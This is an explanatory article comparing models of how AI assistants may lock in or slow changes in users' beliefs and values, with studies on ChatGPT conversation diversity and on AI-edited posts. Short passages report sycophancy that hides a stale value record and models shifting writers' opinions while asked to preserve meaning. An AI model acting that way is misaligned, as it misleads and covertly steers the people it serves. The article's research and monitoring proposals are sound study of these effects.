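A small effect on each user could matter a lot if it moved millions of people in the same direction and they then stopped changing their minds. Experiments on individuals have lasted weeks, too short to show this lock-in, so researchers have turned to mathematical models. Two of these models differ on whether lock-in becomes more or less likely when an AI learns faster from its users.

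*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a single assistant that everyone consults. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) gives each person a separate assistant that keeps a record of their values.

### One assistant that everyone consults

Suppose 100 people want to know how well a new headache remedy works. Every week, each person tries it and gets a somewhat unreliable impression. They tell a shared assistant what they now believe and how sure they are. The assistant combines their reports and tells everyone the result.

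Each person treats the assistant's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the assistant earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. The next week, they report their inflated confidence to the assistant, which counts it again.

Qiu and colleagues measure confidence by *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of a belief. After t measurements, each with variance σ², a person's own evidence has precision p = t/σ². Their overall precision, q, also includes what they accept from others:

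q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

W is the *trust matrix*. Each entry gives the weight that the agent in that row puts on the stated precision of the agent in that column. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other agent, and a weight of 1 means trusting its belief as much as one's own. With one assistant and N − 1 people who don't talk to each other, the matrix is:

| Who is updating | Assistant | Person 1 | Person 2 | … | Person N − 1 |
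|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | … | λ₁ |
| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Person N − 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |

If everyone's precision rises by one unit, the assistant's rises by (N − 1)λ₁. Each person accepts a share λ₂ of that increase, so each gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The amount returned shrinks with each round if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the second case, the returned precision eventually outweighs the precision from real evidence, which grows only by a fixed amount each week.

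Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is higher. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction reaches the threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. They call this a relatively weak condition. The result also holds when trust differs between people and changes slowly over time. (As printed, the theorem refers to each agent's private average, which would converge on the truth anyway. The proof concerns the combined belief.)

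### How wrong the locked-in belief would be

The theorem shows that the group never becomes exactly right, but it doesn't show that the group ends up far from the truth. The model's equations give a rough size for the error if the assistant makes no measurements of its own. With 100 people and a product of 1.1, the final belief is about as accurate as an average of 4,200 separate measurements, so its typical error is 1.5% of a single measurement's. Even with complete trust in both directions, the error is about a tenth of a single measurement's. So the 100 people would lock in a nearly correct view of the remedy.

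The danger is greater if everyone starts with the same mistake, perhaps from a misleading advertisement, because averaging doesn't remove a shared error. It is also greater if the truth changes. For example, if the manufacturer weakens the remedy after 200 rounds, a loop with a product of 1.1 will already have multiplied the group's early confidence nearly 14,000 times, so new experiences of the weaker remedy will barely change the group's beliefs.

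The threshold also depends on how much weight the assistant gives each person as the population grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the assistant gave each of the N − 1 people a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂ whatever the population size, and would exceed 1 only if people trusted the assistant more than themselves. It therefore matters whether a language model sounds more confident when more of its users agree, which can't be determined from the theorem.

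Personal assistants would also change the threshold. With one person per assistant, the product is just λ₁λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if the person or the assistant gives the other's belief more weight than its own. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but these would lock in beliefs only under that condition, and even then people with different beliefs could lock in different ones. A simulation of writing style in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) supports the idea that personalisation preserves variety. A measure of diversity among authors started at about 0.175, and it fell to 0.057 when their models learned only from the group but stayed at 0.171 when each model learned only from its own author. Values may behave differently from writing style.

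### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The starting beliefs came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

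In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and stated a view. The agents then updated their beliefs according to an assigned level of trust, and a larger model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, diversity fell and the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, beliefs averaged about 0.5 at the start and clustered tightly around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

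The instructions probably contributed to the extreme results. They told each agent to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words and not to say "it's a complex issue". An agent that reached a balanced view had no good way to report it.

The language model's own opinions could also explain the convergence. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents typically reach a consensus that depends little on where they started and seems to depend on the subject and on biases from the model's training. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) accounts for such biases by adding a fixed bias to the standard equations for opinion change. Qiu and colleagues report that convergence on an extreme persisted when they changed the starting beliefs. If a group ended at the same extreme whether it began mostly for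 or mostly against, that would point to the model's bias rather than a loop that amplifies what people already think. Repeating the runs with an authority that can't see the group's beliefs would help separate the two explanations.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues also studied real users with WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the corpus, and arranged the concepts in a tree from specific to general. Most of the analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

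Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a branch of 1,000, diversity would be 0.5. It would be 1 if no pair shared a branch smaller than the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts were identical.

The first hypothesis was that diversity falls over time. For value-laden concepts, it fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, it fell for both models. People may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the opposite trends for value-laden concepts.

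The second hypothesis was that diversity starts to fall faster when a new model version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. The researchers looked for a bend in the trend at three such dates and, by their main measure, found a downward bend at all three. Other measures gave less consistent results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, and one showed an upward bend.

They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who each user was, the date, language and other factors. All six versions of this analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but the link was statistically significant in only two. The main measure for value-laden concepts, based on 181 users, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

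These results show changes around the updates, but a new version differs from the old one in many ways. For example, it may be better at some tasks and attract different questions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occur and describe the evidence as early-stage. Isolating the loop's effect would require comparing two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent users.

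The measure also records what people talk about, not what they think. If Ruth and a political opponent both ask about gun control, the measure counts the same concept for both, even though they disagree. Topic diversity could therefore fall while opinions moved further apart, or stay the same while everyone came to agree.

### A personal assistant that remembers old values

Tomašev and colleagues start from a different worry, that an assistant may keep people as they used to be while their circumstances change. Suppose Maya's parents are ageing, so the balance between career and family that would suit her shifts a little every week. Her assistant gives advice that fits the priorities it has learned from years of conversations with her.

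Let V be Maya's present values, M the assistant's record of them, and E the values that would best suit her circumstances. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the model is:

M_new = M + b(V − M)

V_new = V + a(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here b is how fast the assistant learns, a is how strongly it influences Maya, and w is how fast she learns from her own experience. Tomašev and colleagues call this influence "alignment strength", but concede that the term usually means something else. The equations are the same as in the earlier two-rate example, except that the outside pull now changes over time.

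If E moves at a steady speed v, then V and M eventually move at that speed too, and the lags follow in two steps:

1. The record moves by b(V − M) each week. This must equal v, so the gap between Maya and the assistant is v/b.
2. Maya moves by w(E − V) − a(V − M), which must also equal v. Substituting v/b for the gap gives E − V = v(a + b)/(bw).

With b = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lags, in weeks of drift, are:

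| AI's influence, a | Maya's lag behind her circumstances | Gap between Maya and her assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 10 |

Even without the assistant, Maya is 20 weeks behind. Strong influence from the assistant raises the lag to 120 weeks, but the gap between her current values and the assistant's record of them stays the same. A developer who checked only that gap would see no difference between the three rows.

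Maya may not notice either. In the model, people use an assistant less when it fits their values badly, but the fit is equally good in every row. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Sycophancy makes the trap worse by making the assistant appear to fit better than it does, so people keep using it even when its record is out of date.

### Delay and lock-in

Sudden changes in circumstances have a similar effect. In one simulation, the best values shifted after 30 steps. A population with an AI influence of 0.1 soon recovered, while one with an influence of 0.5 was still badly adapted when the run ended at step 150. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped.

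But they also prove that, in their basic model, the effects of any shock eventually die away. Without AI influence, the gap left by a single shock halves about every 14 steps. With an influence of 0.1, it eventually halves every 31 steps, and with 0.5, every 89. At the usual settings, the equations imply that 120 steps after the shock, about 6% of the gap would remain in the weakly influenced population and 37% in the strongly influenced one. So "lock-in" here means a long delay, which can still do serious harm if it lasts a large part of someone's life. In the shared-assistant model, lock-in can be permanent.

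The delay can also spread to institutions. In one extension, schools, laws and workplaces respond partly to outside pressures and partly to what people currently value. Suppose w = 0.05, b = 0.1 and institutions move 5% of the way towards people's values at each step. Compared with the speed of the outside pressures, institutions then change half as fast when the AI has no influence, a third as fast when its influence is 0.1, and a seventh as fast when it is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

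### Whether faster learning helps

In the personal-assistant model, a developer can shorten the lag by updating the record faster. With an AI influence of 0.5, raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts Maya's lag from 120 weeks to 40. If the assistant replaced its record completely every week (b = 1), the lag would be 30 weeks.

The shared-assistant model implies the opposite advice. In that model, the assistant learns from people through λ₁, the weight it puts on each person's belief. With 100 people and λ₂ = 0.1, raising λ₁ from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the product of the three from 0.5 to 2, which takes the group past the threshold.

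λ₁ is a weight and b is a speed, but a developer who trained more heavily on recent feedback could increase both. The advice differs mainly because agreement between the assistant and a person has different effects in the two models. In the shared-assistant model, people treat the assistant's agreement as new evidence, so they become more certain and respond less to their own experience. In the personal-assistant model, the assistant influences Maya only when its record differs from her values, so when they agree, she keeps learning from experience at the same rate, w.

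So it matters whether agreement from an AI lowers w. If raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 also made the assistant so agreeable that w fell from 0.05 to 0.017, Maya's lag would be back at about 120 weeks. If w fell further, the lag would be longer than it was before b was raised.

The value of w might also fall if people let an assistant find things out for them. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) discusses a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI replaces people's own efforts to learn, and so shared knowledge shrinks. Kallel cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, but regards the evidence as partial and says catastrophe isn't guaranteed.

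People may also increasingly learn about the world through the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues add this effect in an appendix. If half of what Maya learns about her circumstances reflects the assistant's record of her, her lag at an AI influence of 0.1 rises from 40 weeks to 90. Updating the record every week would then reduce the lag only to 45 weeks.

A third model shows that the supply of new evidence also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of evidence at the start and then learn only from each other and from an AI. The AI's output is a mixture of its previous output and a weighted average of people's current beliefs. If people listen mostly to their own group, a majority's views can count for too much even without the AI. An AI that updates quickly picks up this distortion and feeds it back to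 people.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a range of training weights improves learning across all the plausible social networks and patterns of AI use if the AI updates slowly enough, but that no such range exists if it updates too fast. They also find that several AIs, each trained on a local group or a particular topic, improve learning reliably even when they update fast. Replacing these with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

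Nobody in that model receives any evidence after the start, so a fast AI has nothing new to learn from people. Maya, however, learns about her parents' needs every week. Faster learning therefore seems most useful where people keep getting evidence from outside the system and responding to it. It is more likely to do harm where they mostly repeat what the AI told them.

The shared-assistant and personal-assistant models agree about some other changes a developer or user might make:

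| Change | Shared assistant | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The AI learns more from users | Brings lock-in closer | Shortens the delay |
| People give the AI's views less weight | Makes lock-in less likely | Shortens the delay |
| People get better evidence of their own | Makes the final belief more accurate but leaves the threshold the same | Shortens the delay, if it makes them learn faster |

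Reducing how much people defer to the assistant helps in both models, so it is safer advice than any particular speed of retraining.

### What the models leave out

The shared-assistant model concerns questions with a true answer, such as how well a remedy works. There may be no true answer to how much Maya should value her career over her family, so the theorem can't show that a group has locked in the wrong answer. The mechanism could still apply to values if hearing an assistant agree made people more confident in them. But researchers would have to measure whether people can still reconsider their values, rather than how far they are from the truth.

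Tomašev and colleagues assume that there is a best set of values for the circumstances and that moving towards it is good. By this measure, an opponent of slavery in a society that depended on it would count as badly adapted. They acknowledge that their model can't distinguish helpful from harmful change. They also acknowledge that an assistant that anchored people to their old values might protect them if human rights were eroding. In that case, a lag of 120 weeks could be welcome.

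The basic version of their model also assumes that an assistant knows only its user's past. Real assistants bring in other information, which can change minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research suggesting that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they consider it less biased than a human source. Qiu and colleagues' theorem also omits fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people, both of which they list as forces against lock-in.

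Outside information can also push everyone the same way. In another extension, Tomašev and colleagues let a developer's chosen values pull on every assistant's record. Suppose two groups would naturally settle at +1 and −1 on some question, and the developer's values are at 0. If the assistants' influence and learning rate are both 0.1, and the developer's pull on the record is as strong as the user's, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Unlike the delay in the basic model, this convergence lasts as long as the pull does. Faster learning from users again preserves more of the difference between the groups, which settle at about ±0.7 if the learning rate b is raised to 0.4.

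Language models already exert a similar pull when they edit people's writing. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example towards gun control and against atheism, and those from different companies did so in largely similar ways.

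A mathematical model shows how shifts in opinion can grow as people read each other's AI-edited posts. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 1. One edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.55. If people give their original view a weight of 20% and the posts they read a weight of 80%, opinions eventually settle at about 0.64, nearly three times the shift from a single edit. The calculation keeps the AI's bias fixed, so it covers only the influence of AI on people. If developers then trained new AI models on the edited posts, the bias could change too, but the calculation doesn't show by how much.

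### What to monitor

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about quantities that researchers could measure.

| What to track | How to measure it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion | Ask random samples of users and non-users the same questions every year, outside the product | Whether people's positions converge, and not only their topics |
| Response to new evidence | Randomly assign people an agreeable or a neutral assistant, then give everyone the same new facts | Whether agreement makes people harder to persuade |
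| Source of training data | Record how much feedback comes from people who had used earlier versions | How much of the data the system may have influenced |
| Age of stored preferences | Ask users to restate their preferences and compare the answers with the assistant's record | How quickly the record follows a change of mind |
| Shared bias | Have many models edit the same human-written posts | Whether different products push people in the same direction |
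| Effect of new versions | Release each version to random groups on different dates, including one version trained without recent user data | Whether learning from recent users reduces diversity |

The response to new evidence is the most urgent of these, because it bears on whether faster learning helps. A study could begin with factual questions, such as the effects of a policy, and then test values by giving people a strong argument or an unfamiliar case. It should measure both how much people change their views and how sure they say they are.

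Asking models for their opinions is a poor way to find shared bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions models stated and the direction of their edits. On atheism, models expressed a favourable opinion but edited posts to be less favourable. The researchers also tested X's Grok-based "Explain this post" feature on posts about abortion. Its explanations supported the writer's stance more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice, and the researchers traced this difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model. An auditor should therefore test the finished feature as well as the model behind it.

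User satisfaction can't replace these measurements, because people tend to give above-average ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Usage can't either, because in the personal-assistant model it stays the same while Maya falls further behind.

Comparing users with held-out individuals can also understate an effect on a whole population. Suppose nearly everyone has an assistant with an influence of 0.5, and people also move 5% of the way towards their friends' values each week, the default in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations. Users lag by 120 weeks. A held-out person lags by 70 weeks because their friends all use assistants, but would lag by only 20 if nobody used one. The comparison would show a 50-week difference when the true effect is 100 weeks. Researchers could reduce this error by holding out whole towns or schools, so that held-out people mostly talk to each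 other.

Most of this work needs data that companies hold. According to *Long-term Measurements*, chatbot owners keep much of the field data private, although some researchers use public transcripts or donated conversations. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run randomised tests on their own chatbots. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for volunteers. An extension could vary how often the chatbot agrees with people, but it couldn't vary what the next version learns from them, so only the developer can test the complete loop.
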